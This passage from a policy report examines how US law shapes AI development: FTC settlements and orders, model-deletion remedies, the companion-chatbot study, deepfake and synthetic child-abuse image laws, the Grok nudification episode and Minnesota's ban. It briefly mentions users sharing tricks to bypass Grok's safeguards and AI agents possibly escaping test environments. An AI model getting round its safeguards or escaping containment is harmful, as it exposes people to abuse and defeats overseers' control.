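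Dozens of similar cases followed, and nearly every company settled. A typical order required a "comprehensive information security program" and outside audits every two years for 20 years. Each complaint listed the company's mistakes, such as keeping default passwords or storing card numbers unencrypted, and other companies learned what to avoid.

In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the settlements worked much like common law. Privacy lawyers studied them as precedents, the Commission was reasonably consistent across cases, and its demands became more specific over time. It began by holding companies to their own privacy policies and ended up expecting certain practices from all companies.

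But judges make common law after hearing both sides, while a settlement contains only the terms one company accepted, often because going to court would have cost more. For years, no appeals court had ruled on whether the FTC could treat weak security as an unfair practice.

The hotel company Wyndham challenged the FTC's power to police data security. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and according to the FTC they took the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that the ban on unfair practices did not cover computer security and that it had no notice of what the law required. It warned that the FTC could next sue supermarkets for not sweeping up banana peels. In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers had slipped would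 hardly deserve immunity. The judges also thought Wyndham had fair notice, because the statute called for weighing the likely harm against the cost of preventing it, and a company that had already been hacked twice could do that calculation. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, and Wyndham settled a few months later.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, won its challenge to an FTC order in 2018. Someone in its billing department had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with data on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program, using much the same language it had put in its settlements for years. The Eleventh Circuit threw the order out. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, but held that the order was unenforceable because it did not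 require or prohibit anything specific. If the FTC and LabMD later disagreed about what was reasonable, a judge would have to make up the standard in a hearing about whether to punish LabMD for violating it.

The FTC can therefore bring a case under a general standard, as Wyndham allows, but LabMD makes it hard to resolve the case with a general order. After LabMD, the Commission began writing more specific orders that require controls such as encryption, and a yearly certification by a senior executive.

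The Institute for Law & AI has suggested that the FTC approach AI as it approached data security. The FTC could argue that releasing a model without following good safety practices is unfair, then reach settlements that require specified practices and outside audits. Case by case, these settlements might come to resemble a licensing system, though the institute thought the approach could only be a stopgap.

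LabMD would be a bigger obstacle to FTC orders on frontier models than it was to orders on data security. By 2018 security engineers broadly agreed on what a careful company did, so the FTC could write those practices into an order. They agree much less on how to keep a frontier model under control. An order to take "reasonable steps against loss of control" would probably fail for the same reason the LabMD order did. An order to log everything an AI agent does and have outsiders test each model might survive, but the FTC would first have to persuade a judge that leaving those steps out was unfair to consumers.

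### What the AI cases police

The table sorts the main AI cases by what the FTC objected to. The years are those of the first announcement.

| Case | What the FTC objected to | Money | Main order terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims about AI** | | | |
| DoNotPay, 2024 | "Robot lawyer" never tested against human lawyers | $193,000 | No unsupported claims of matching a professional |
| Evolv, 2024 | Overstated claims about a weapons scanner | None | Some schools may cancel contracts |
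| Workado, 2025 | "98% accurate" AI-text detector was right about half the time | None | Evidence required for accuracy claims |
| Cox and two partners, 2026 | AI listening service that did not exist | $930,000 | 20 years of record-keeping and checks |
| **Data used to build AI** | | | |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Face recognition built on users' photos | None | Delete the photos and the models |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's data collected without parents' consent | $1.5 million | Delete the data and the algorithms |
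| **What a system does** | | | |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | None | Five-year ban, then testing and monitoring |
| Rytr, 2024 | Tool could write fake reviews | None | Ban on review-writing tools, withdrawn in 2025 |

Most of the cases about companies' claims would look much the same if the product had not involved AI. Operation AI Comply, in September 2024, covered DoNotPay, Rytr and three get-rich schemes whose sellers promised that AI would earn customers a passive income from online shops. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff called those three cases "oldies but not-so-goodies". The FTC said one of the schemes, Ascend, had taken at least $25 million from its customers.

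The FTC's case against Evolv came closer to regulating safety. Evolv sold scanners to schools and said that AI let them detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The FTC described a school where a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, half of the alarms were false. But the FTC charged Evolv with exaggerating, and did not say how well a weapons scanner has to work. The same charge would not have applied to a company that sold an equally bad scanner and admitted how poorly it worked.

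### Making a company delete its model

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition by default for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and those users could not switch it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after telling them it would delete everything. Harvard's JOLT Digest reported that the company used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses under a different name, now Paravision.

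The FTC made Everalbum delete both the photos and the models trained on them, because the models were the valuable part and would have kept working without the photos. The lawyers Singer and Goodyear, in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, called this a significant development. The FTC had included a similar requirement in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, but that company had already collapsed.

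In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department used the remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app offered weight-loss help to children as young as eight. WW had to delete the data it had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission, along with any algorithms it had built with that data. It also paid a $1.5 million fine because it had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for which Congress had authorized fines. Everalbum paid no fine because it had broken only Section 5.

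An order to delete a model is one of the few FTC remedies that would worry a frontier developer. Training a leading model can cost far more than any fine the Commission has collected in an AI case, and rebuilding it without the disputed data could take months. A developer would therefore fight such an order much harder than Everalbum did. Judges might also be reluctant to destroy a model used by hundreds of millions of people when only a small part of its training data was tainted.

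The bigger limitation is that deletion penalizes companies for how they got their data. A company may have to delete a harmless photo sorter because it obtained the photos unlawfully, but the remedy doesn't cover a model that can help someone build a weapon if that model learned entirely from lawfully obtained textbooks. The remedy gives developers a strong reason to keep track of their data, which is useful, but no reason to test what the finished model can do.

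### Rite Aid, Rytr and the system's behavior

Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Its database held tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry. One person's picture once set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Employees followed customers, accused them in front of their families, or searched them, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC said false matches were more likely in Black and Asian neighborhoods.

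Rite Aid had not promoted its system to shoppers, and mostly had not told them it existed. The FTC argued that using it this way was unfair because shoppers had suffered real injuries and could not avoid cameras they didn't know about. It also said Rite Aid could have prevented many of the mistakes cheaply by testing the system, setting minimum standards for images and training its staff.

The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. If the company resumes using it after that, it must assess the risks to consumers, test the system for accuracy and bias, keep monitoring it, and switch it off if it can't control the risks. These requirements are the closest the FTC has come to an AI safety standard. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said at the time that he saw the settlement as a baseline for other companies. In effect, he hoped that settlements would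 again build up into a kind of common law.

Rite Aid was an easy target, though. It was in bankruptcy when it settled, it had already broken an earlier FTC order on data security, and the injuries had accumulated over eight years. It was also the user of the system, and the case did not concern the vendors who built it.

Rytr sold a writing assistant that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed product review full of invented specifics, and some subscribers had generated thousands of these reviews. In 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with unfairness and with giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The two Republican commissioners, one of whom was Andrew Ferguson, dissented, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

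By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the only other commissioner was also a Republican. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency was to review its existing orders and drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr order was the first it set aside, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC concluded that the facts in its own complaint had never amounted to a violation. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025), took this to mean that the Commission would want evidence of consumer harm before calling an AI product unfair. The statute also covers practices that are only "likely" to cause injury, so requiring such evidence would be the current commissioners' choice, which later ones could reverse.

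The means-and-instrumentalities theory survived in a narrower form. Five months later the FTC used it against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works for supplying Cox with misleading marketing materials. A frontier model that helps a criminal is much more like Rytr's writing assistant than like false sales materials, because it has many honest uses and they have none. The Institute for Law & AI had suggested using the theory against a developer if criminals foreseeably misuse its model, but the Rytr reversal makes that very unlikely under this Commission.

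Rytr also exposed a weakness in the idea of a common law of settlements. A court that abandons a precedent has to explain why, in a case with two opposing sides. In Rytr's case, two commissioners voted to drop the order, the company agreed, and nobody was left to argue for keeping it.

### The companion-chatbot study

On September 11, 2025, after a 3-0 vote, the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking about chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. The orders were enforceable under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency run general studies. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) began with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide.

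The questions went well beyond advertising. In the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the Commission gave each company 45 days to provide sworn answers on matters such as:

- how it trained and tested any model it had built itself, including by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make the model misbehave
- what harms it had looked for before release, and what results it considered good enough to go ahead
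- which safeguards it had considered and rejected, and why
- the job title of whoever approved each release

A regulator of frontier models would want much the same information. Four of the companies that received orders, Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, develop their own large models, and the order covered companion products still in development. The Commission can therefore already demand internal information from developers, though here it used that power to learn about harm to children. The order did not mention weapons, hacking or loss of control.

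The study has produced little so far. In June 2026, nine months after the orders, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish a report "sometime next year". He said these studies usually take about five years, and that he had kept the list of companies short because he didn't want to describe an industry that had already changed. By that June, at least seven states had already restricted how chatbots deal with minors.

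In its report, the FTC can publish confidential business information from the companies' answers only in aggregate or anonymous form, so parents may learn that some companies rejected a safeguard but not which ones.

Ferguson said he wanted to understand the market before suing anyone in it, telling MLex, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." This is sensible for a new kind of product, but even a fast study leaves children using the chatbots for about two years before the Commission reaches a conclusion. That summer the FTC also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, and it confirmed the investigation on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

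### Money, courts and time

A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine, so the FTC often can't fine a company until it breaks an order from an earlier case. Most frontier developers have never signed such an order. Breaking one can cost up to $53,088 per violation, so the total can be large for a company with millions of users. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, mainly for breaking an order it had signed in 2012.

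Until 2021 the FTC could at least take back what a company had gained. For decades it had gone straight to federal court under Section 13(b) of its statute, which allows injunctions, and judges had ordered refunds as well. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that "injunction" means an order to stop and does not include money. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay about $1.27 billion.

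The FTC fell back on a slower method. First it had to win a cease-and-desist order before its own administrative judge. Then it had to go to federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit blocked the first step for deceptive advertising, as Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explained. The FTC had ordered Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, to stop advertising products as "free" when most taxpayers couldn't use the free version. The court held that deceptive advertising claims are so similar to common-law fraud that they must be tried in federal court.

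The Fifth Circuit covers only Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. Intuit, which is based in California, chose the Fifth, and any national AI company could do the same. The ruling did not decide whether the FTC can still try unfairness cases itself, and PPC Land noted that the ruling doesn't obviously affect settlements. But a company that expects to beat the FTC in court has less reason to settle, and most of the Commission's standards have come from settlements.

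The FTC can still get money when a company breaks a formal rule. Congress sometimes makes this easy by treating a breach of a new statute as a breach of a rule, as it did for platforms under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Otherwise the Commission has to write the rule itself, which is very slow. In 1978 it proposed limiting television advertisements for sugary foods aimed at children. A Washington Post editorial accused it of becoming a "great national nanny", as Techdirt recalled, and Congress then cut back its powers. The law professor Jeffrey Lubbers calculated in 2015 that rules made under the special procedures Congress gave the FTC had taken more than five years on average. Lina Khan's FTC began work on a rule about commercial surveillance and automated decisions in August 2022. It had not proposed a text when she stepped down as chair in January 2025, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT, GPT-4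 and o1 in the meantime.

The agency is also small. In May 2025 Ferguson told Congress that he planned to cut its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. The FTC had more than 1,700 employees in the late 1970s. Its staff also deal with mergers, scams, debt collectors and funeral homes, and few of them could evaluate a frontier model.

Finally, a president can now change the Commission's priorities almost at will. Commissioners used to have some protection from being fired, and no more than three of the five could come from one party. Trump fired the two Democrats, Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025. Slaughter sued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that the president may remove FTC commissioners without giving a reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) described this authority as a powerful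 tool for imposing a president's policies. Three of the five seats were empty when the FTC finished the Cox case. A future president could use the same power to push the Commission toward AI safety, but companies planning several years ahead can't rely on a standard that could change after each presidential election.

### Which standards could last

The best-supported standard is that a company needs evidence for what it claims about its AI. Democratic and Republican majorities have both enforced it. Ferguson voted for the DoNotPay case while in the minority and brought the Workado and Cox cases as chairman. The standard could apply to a frontier developer that says outside experts have tested its model for help with biological weapons, or that its agents can't leave a test environment. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so it would not have to survey ChatGPT subscribers to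 show that such claims matter to them.

A developer could avoid this liability by no longer making such claims. State law may partly prevent that, because California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks, though each company still decides how much to promise in its own. If a company broke its framework, the FTC could call that deception and obtain a nationwide order, provided it could show that the framework was likely to mislead consumers.

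The rule on data is also fairly solid, at least for photos and children's records, where consent is easy to define. No court has tested it on anything like a frontier model.

Support for a standard on what AI systems may do is much weaker, resting mostly on Rite Aid, a single settlement with a bankrupt company after years of documented injuries. The FTC could reasonably extend that approach to consumer products whose failures are already visible. For instance, it could require a company to test a children's chatbot before release and withdraw it if it encourages self-harm. Such an order could name specific tests, which would help avoid the vagueness that made the LabMD order unenforceable, and the injured people would be the company's own users.

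The FTC's unfairness test is poorly suited to frontier risk, since most of the likely victims are not the developer's customers and the Commission lacks the expertise to say which precautions are enough. Commentators quoted by the Institute for Law & AI called the test an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. The FTC's approach also takes time. Thirteen years passed between the Eli Lilly settlement and the Wyndham ruling, during which the FTC could learn from hundreds of data breaches because none was a catastrophe.

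## Do laws against deepfakes and synthetic child abuse images change how models are built?

The FTC has settled very little about what an AI system may do, but legislators have been much clearer about deepfakes and synthetic child abuse images. By June 2026, 48 states had laws on nonconsensual deepfakes, synthetic child sexual abuse material or both, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Most of these laws punish the person who makes or shares an image, so they give developers little reason to build their models differently. A few apply to the company that supplies the tool. A federal appeals court suspended the strictest of those, Minnesota's, two months after it took effect.

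### Whom the laws bind

A typical fake nude involves a developer that trains a model, a company that puts it in an app, a user who asks for the picture, and a platform that hosts it. Legislators can target any of these four.

| Who must obey | Examples | Duty | Pressure on how models are built |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who makes or shares the image | Most state deepfake laws, federal obscenity law, the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Do not make or publish it | Almost none |
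| The platform that hosts it | The rest of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal laws in Florida and Utah | Take it down on request | Slight |
| The supplier of the tool | Minnesota's 2026 ban, Texas and California laws on "nudify" services | Do not offer the capability | Strong |

MultiState's total covers two subjects, so the number of states with a law on either one alone may be lower. In an older count, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had found at least 22 states with some kind of ban on election deepfakes by April 2025, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025).

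Laws that punish users work only when prosecutors can identify the user. RAINN, an organization that campaigns against sexual violence, told Minnesota legislators that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them, and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) repeats this claim. Even when prosecutors do find the culprit, a conviction stops only that user and doesn't change the tool.

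The first laws on suppliers covered nudify services, which exist mainly to undress people in photographs. These laws mattered little to developers of general-purpose models, most of whom already blocked such requests. At the end of 2025, however, one of these developers made it easy to undress people in photographs.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has criminal provisions and rules for platforms. Since May 2025 it has been a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. A fake counts if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and the law exempts matters of public concern. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

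Congress gave platforms another year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to let people report these images and must remove them, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) explained these requirements when it began enforcing them. They apply to sites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), each violation can cost a platform $53,088, the same as a breach of an FTC order.

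Early enforcement consisted mostly of warnings. Ferguson wrote to Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit and other large companies before the deadline. The FTC then sent letters to 12 companies offering nudify tools. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for victims whose requests had gone unanswered after 48 hours.

The letters to the nudify companies show how limited the Act is. The FTC told the companies they had to remove intimate images on request, but it could not use this Act to make them stop producing the images. A company could keep selling fake nudes without violating the removal duty if it deleted each one promptly after a complaint.

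The definition of an intimate image covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini usually doesn't qualify, even if she finds it humiliating.

The Act puts some indirect pressure on a company that both makes and hosts images to block requests for fake nudes. If its chatbot posts thousands of these images on its own social network, the company has to process the complaints, and blocking the requests may be cheaper. A developer that only hands the image to the user doesn't face this pressure, because the complaints go to whichever platform the user posts it on.

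### Images of children who do not exist

The First Amendment limits how legislators can restrict images, and the limits depend on what the image shows. In 1982 the Supreme Court let states ban child pornography even when it isn't legally obscene, mainly because making it involves abusing a child. Twenty years later, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Court refused to extend that reasoning to images made without using a real child.

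Congress had banned pictures that "appear to be" of a minor. The government argued that such pictures could encourage abusers, and that if computer images became good enough, defendants would claim that real photographs were fake. The Court thought the link to actual abuse was too indirect. It also held that the government can't ban lawful speech just to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute. But nobody had challenged a separate ban on altering pictures of real, identifiable children, so the Court left it in place, noting that those images affect the children's interests. A fake nude of a real 14-year-old therefore has a much weaker claim to constitutional protection than a picture of an invented one.

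Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which narrowed the ban on computer images to those "indistinguishable" from pictures of a real minor. The act also created an offense for obscene images of child sexual abuse, whether or not the child exists. Obscenity has no First Amendment protection, but it is harder to prove because jurors have to find that the image appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards, and has no serious artistic, scientific or other value.

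Prosecutors used the obscenity offense against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, in *United States v. Anderegg*. They accused him of using Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, to make thousands of sexual images of children, and of sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images. The Supreme Court had held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their own homes, and the judge thought this covered images of children who don't exist. He let the production and distribution charges go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit.

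The appeal matters to users but much less to developers. It concerns what a person may keep at home, and prosecutors charged only Anderegg, not Stability AI, the company behind the model.

The law on real abuse images has affected models more directly, through their training data. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Possessing such images is a crime, so anyone who had downloaded the whole collection was at legal risk. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the collection, withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following August. This is probably the clearest case of a law on abuse images changing what goes into a model. But models already trained on the original collection could not be recalled,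 because people had copies of them.

### Adults and elections

Laws about intimate images of real adults have done fairly well in court. In 2020, for instance, Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's law against sharing such images without consent, even under the most demanding constitutional test.

Election deepfakes are harder to ban because they are usually about politicians, and the First Amendment protects political speech, including satire and many false statements. In 2024 Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal and soon signed two laws, one banning certain deceptive election content and the other requiring large platforms to block or label it. Kohls sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez suspended most of the ban within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. He thought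 California could have relied more on people answering false speech with true speech. He also ruled against the platform law, but on the basis of Section 230.

Minnesota's election law, which makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes before a vote, has lasted longer. Kohls challenged it too, and the social media company X filed its own suit in April 2025. As of July 2026 the law had survived, according to Fortune (2026). In 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, held in Kohls's case that even someone with a free-speech claim must clearly show that waiting for a full ruling would do irreparable harm. Under that rule, a law can stay in force without any court deciding that it is constitutional.

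These election laws regulate what people and platforms may distribute, and none of them requires developers to change a model. Courts scrutinize restrictions on distribution most closely when the content is political.

### What Grok allowed

The best test of all these laws began in December 2025, when xAI gave every Grok user tools for making and editing images. People could ask Grok to edit a photograph of a real person to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. On X, which Elon Musk also controls, the results could reach the public immediately. RAINN later told Minnesota legislators about a study of a new tool on "a prominent social media site", evidently X. The study estimated that the tool had produced 3 million realistic sexualized images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children.

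Other developers had already made choices that prevented most of this. A company can leave sexual images out of the training data, as Stability AI did for a later version of Stable Diffusion in 2022. It can also refuse certain requests, check each picture before the user sees it, or block edits to photographs of real people. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says in a lawsuit that most major developers had designed their products not to produce sexualized images. He also says Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and set few limits on sexual content, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). xAI had advertised a "spicy mode".

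The first officials to act used existing laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on January 14, 2026, and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He relied on public decency laws and a two-week-old law on deepfake pornography, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In the letter, he told xAI to stop creating the images and helping others create them.

Then 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI. They acknowledged that other AI products had similar problems but said Grok deserved special attention because its sexual content was "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They wanted xAI to delete existing images, act against users who had made illegal ones, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their pictures, as described in the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney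 General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act was little help that month. Prosecutors could already use it to prosecute people who published fake nudes, but the duty on platforms would not begin for another four months. Many of the pictures also showed people in swimwear or underwear, which the Act doesn't cover.

### What changed, and why

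xAI's first response, early in January, was to limit image editing on X to paying customers. Virginia's complaint says this didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". On January 14 the company said it had restricted image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). But Grok went on undressing people after xAI brought in its safeguards, as Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* noted. Virginia says that users could still do it through Grok's separate app and website, and that xAI was slow to act when people openly shared tricks for getting round the limits.

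The company disputes this. It says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). By July it had started suing users itself.

The January changes are hard to credit to American law. xAI made them before any American court had acted, during a worldwide scandal in which Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. The second change came on the day Bonta announced his investigation, so the threat of enforcement may have helped. But xAI had already faced weeks of criticism, and the other developers had put their safeguards in place without a Minnesota-style ban. Concerns about reputation and business customers probably mattered more than the law.

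The lawsuits arrived later, and most of the public ones rely on general consumer law.

| 2026 | Who acted | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | California | Public-decency and deepfake laws | Investigation and cease-and-desist letter |
| January | 35 attorneys general | Joint demand | Letter |
| March 24 | Baltimore | City consumer-protection ordinance | Lawsuit |
| August 1 | Minnesota | Ban on nudification tools | In force until October 2, then suspended |
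| November 23 | Virginia and Oregon | State consumer-protection acts | Lawsuits |

Baltimore argues that xAI broke the city's consumer-protection ordinance by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Virginia says the companies misled people about their safeguards, and it is seeking an injunction and $2,500 for each willful violation. These are deception claims, with the same weakness as the FTC's cases. It would be hard to accuse xAI of hiding a feature it called "spicy mode", so the plaintiffs have to focus on what it said about safety.

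Victims have sued as well. Five children have brought a class action against xAI, two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters, and a British member of Parliament has sued over fake images of herself. None of the American cases appears to have produced a verdict or a settlement yet. But SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General. For other developers deciding whether to release a similar feature, that figure may matter more than any statute.

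### Minnesota bans the tool

Minnesota's legislature had been hearing from victims of a different case, in which a man had used AI to make pornographic images of more than 80 women he knew. One of them, Molly Kelly, was six months pregnant when she found out. The man was her husband's best friend. She told legislators that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make a fake nude "in the time it takes to walk between classes".

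Minnesota's legislators decided to regulate the software, and passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who controls a website, app or other software must not let a user "nudify" a picture, or do it for them, whether or not the user shares the result. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it.

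The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A thousand violations could cost a company $500 million, compared with $2.5 million at Virginia's rate. Victims can also sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

The law exempts software that requires real technical or artistic skill to produce the image. This protects traditional photo-editing software, which an expert can misuse with enough effort. The law puts the burden on products that make the image easy to produce, and how easy it is depends largely on how developers design the product.

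xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect. It said it would have "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok's image editing, including for lawful pictures. If so, this law would affect the product in a way that most deepfake laws don't. Minnesota replied that xAI could adjust the tool, citing the company's own evidence that it could switch off parts of the editing feature selectively. They could both be right, because filters that catch nearly all of the banned images will also block some harmless ones.

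xAI and Minnesota disagree about whether the law regulates speech or a machine. xAI says that the ban depends on what a picture shows, so the state would normally have to prove that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Minnesota says that a nudification feature is a function, like the code for a 3D-printed gun or a program that breaks copyright locks, and quotes a court that compared such programs to lock picks. On that view, none of xAI's own speech is at stake. The state adds that xAI can't argue on behalf of users who want to nudify people, because xAI bans them from doing so and takes some of them to court.

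Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, had no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk but thought the law was badly drafted and much too broad. The criticism has some merit. The text has no exception for consent, so it seems to cover adults who want to edit their own photographs. State law also defines intimate parts to include the inner thigh, so a realistic edit that puts someone in a swimsuit could be covered. This broad definition fills the gap in the federal Act but also covers many pictures that nobody minds.

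So far the courts have mostly avoided the question. In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's nudification law, because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss who was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while xAI's challenge continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). So legislators in other states who want to copy Minnesota can't tell whether the whole approach is at risk or only the way its law was drafted.

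### Testing for images that nobody may make

To find out whether its safeguards work, a developer has to try to make the model produce harmful output. With synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a test that gets past the safeguards may be a crime, because it produces an illegal image. Congress wrote the federal child-pornography laws to stop people from making and keeping such material, and those laws have no clear exemption for someone testing a model's safeguards.

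Developers can test indirectly. They can check whether a model can produce sexual images of adults and whether it can depict children, and assume that a model with both abilities could combine them. They can also test whether the system refuses a forbidden request, without letting it generate anything. But neither method shows how often a determined user would succeed. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers examine models directly, under strict conditions.

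Minnesota's law neither requires developers to test their models nor exempts those who do. An employee testing a model inside the company may not count as a "user", but an outside evaluator with access to the product probably would. Even if the evaluator used a photograph of a consenting colleague, a test that produced a prohibited image would seem to violate the law. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue, but a company's lawyers may still advise against inviting outsiders to test its models.

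### From fake images to frontier risk

Removal duties don't work against the risks from frontier models. A fake nude does more harm the longer it stays online, so taking it down within 48 hours limits the damage, but removing instructions for making a pathogen is too late once the wrong person has read them. The removal process also depends on a complaint from a victim, and there are no victims before an attack.

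Laws against making and sharing images are also a poor model for preventing mass-casualty attacks. The threat of a criminal record may deter a teenager, but it probably won't deter someone planning such an attack.

Minnesota's approach is more promising because it makes the supplier responsible for what its product lets people do, regardless of what the company has promised or whether anyone can find the user. A frontier law could similarly forbid developers to offer a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. A state might even find it easier to defend a rule on AI agents that hack than one on images, because breaking into a computer is plainly conduct rather than speech. It would have a harder time defending a rule on written instructions, which are closer to ordinary speech.

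But legislators could ban nudification partly because few people will defend it. Hacking skill is different, because people who secure computer systems need it too. For a model with that skill, something like a duty to test safeguards and keep them up to a stated standard would work better than a flat ban. It would also avoid fining a company $500,000 every time a user got past good safeguards.

The supplier also has to keep control of the model to be able to restrict it after release. xAI could restrict Grok in January because people used it through xAI's own services, but nobody could restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers. A law like Minnesota's might discourage a company from releasing a dangerous model for download, but only if the law is in force before the release.

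Legal permission to test is the easiest part to transfer to frontier developers, who need it too. Checking whether a model can help with a weapon may involve information the government restricts, and testing an agent's hacking skills can break computer-crime laws if the agent escapes the test environment. A statute could specify who may run these tests and under what security, and protect people who follow the rules. Synthetic CSAM would be a good place to start, since almost nobody wants models to produce it and the obstacle to testing is largely legal.

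## Can lawsuits and companion-chatbot laws change how chatbots are designed?

Minnesota tried to ban a capability of image tools, but families and attorneys general have mostly gone to court over chatbots that talk to people in distress, while legislators have passed laws on companion chatbots. Companies have made substantial changes since the first prominent suit in October 2024. OpenAI has added parental controls and age checks, and Character.AI no longer lets minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters. But no jury appears to have decided a chatbot-death case yet, and the best-known changes control who uses a chatbot more than how the underlying model behaves.

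### How a death becomes a legal claim

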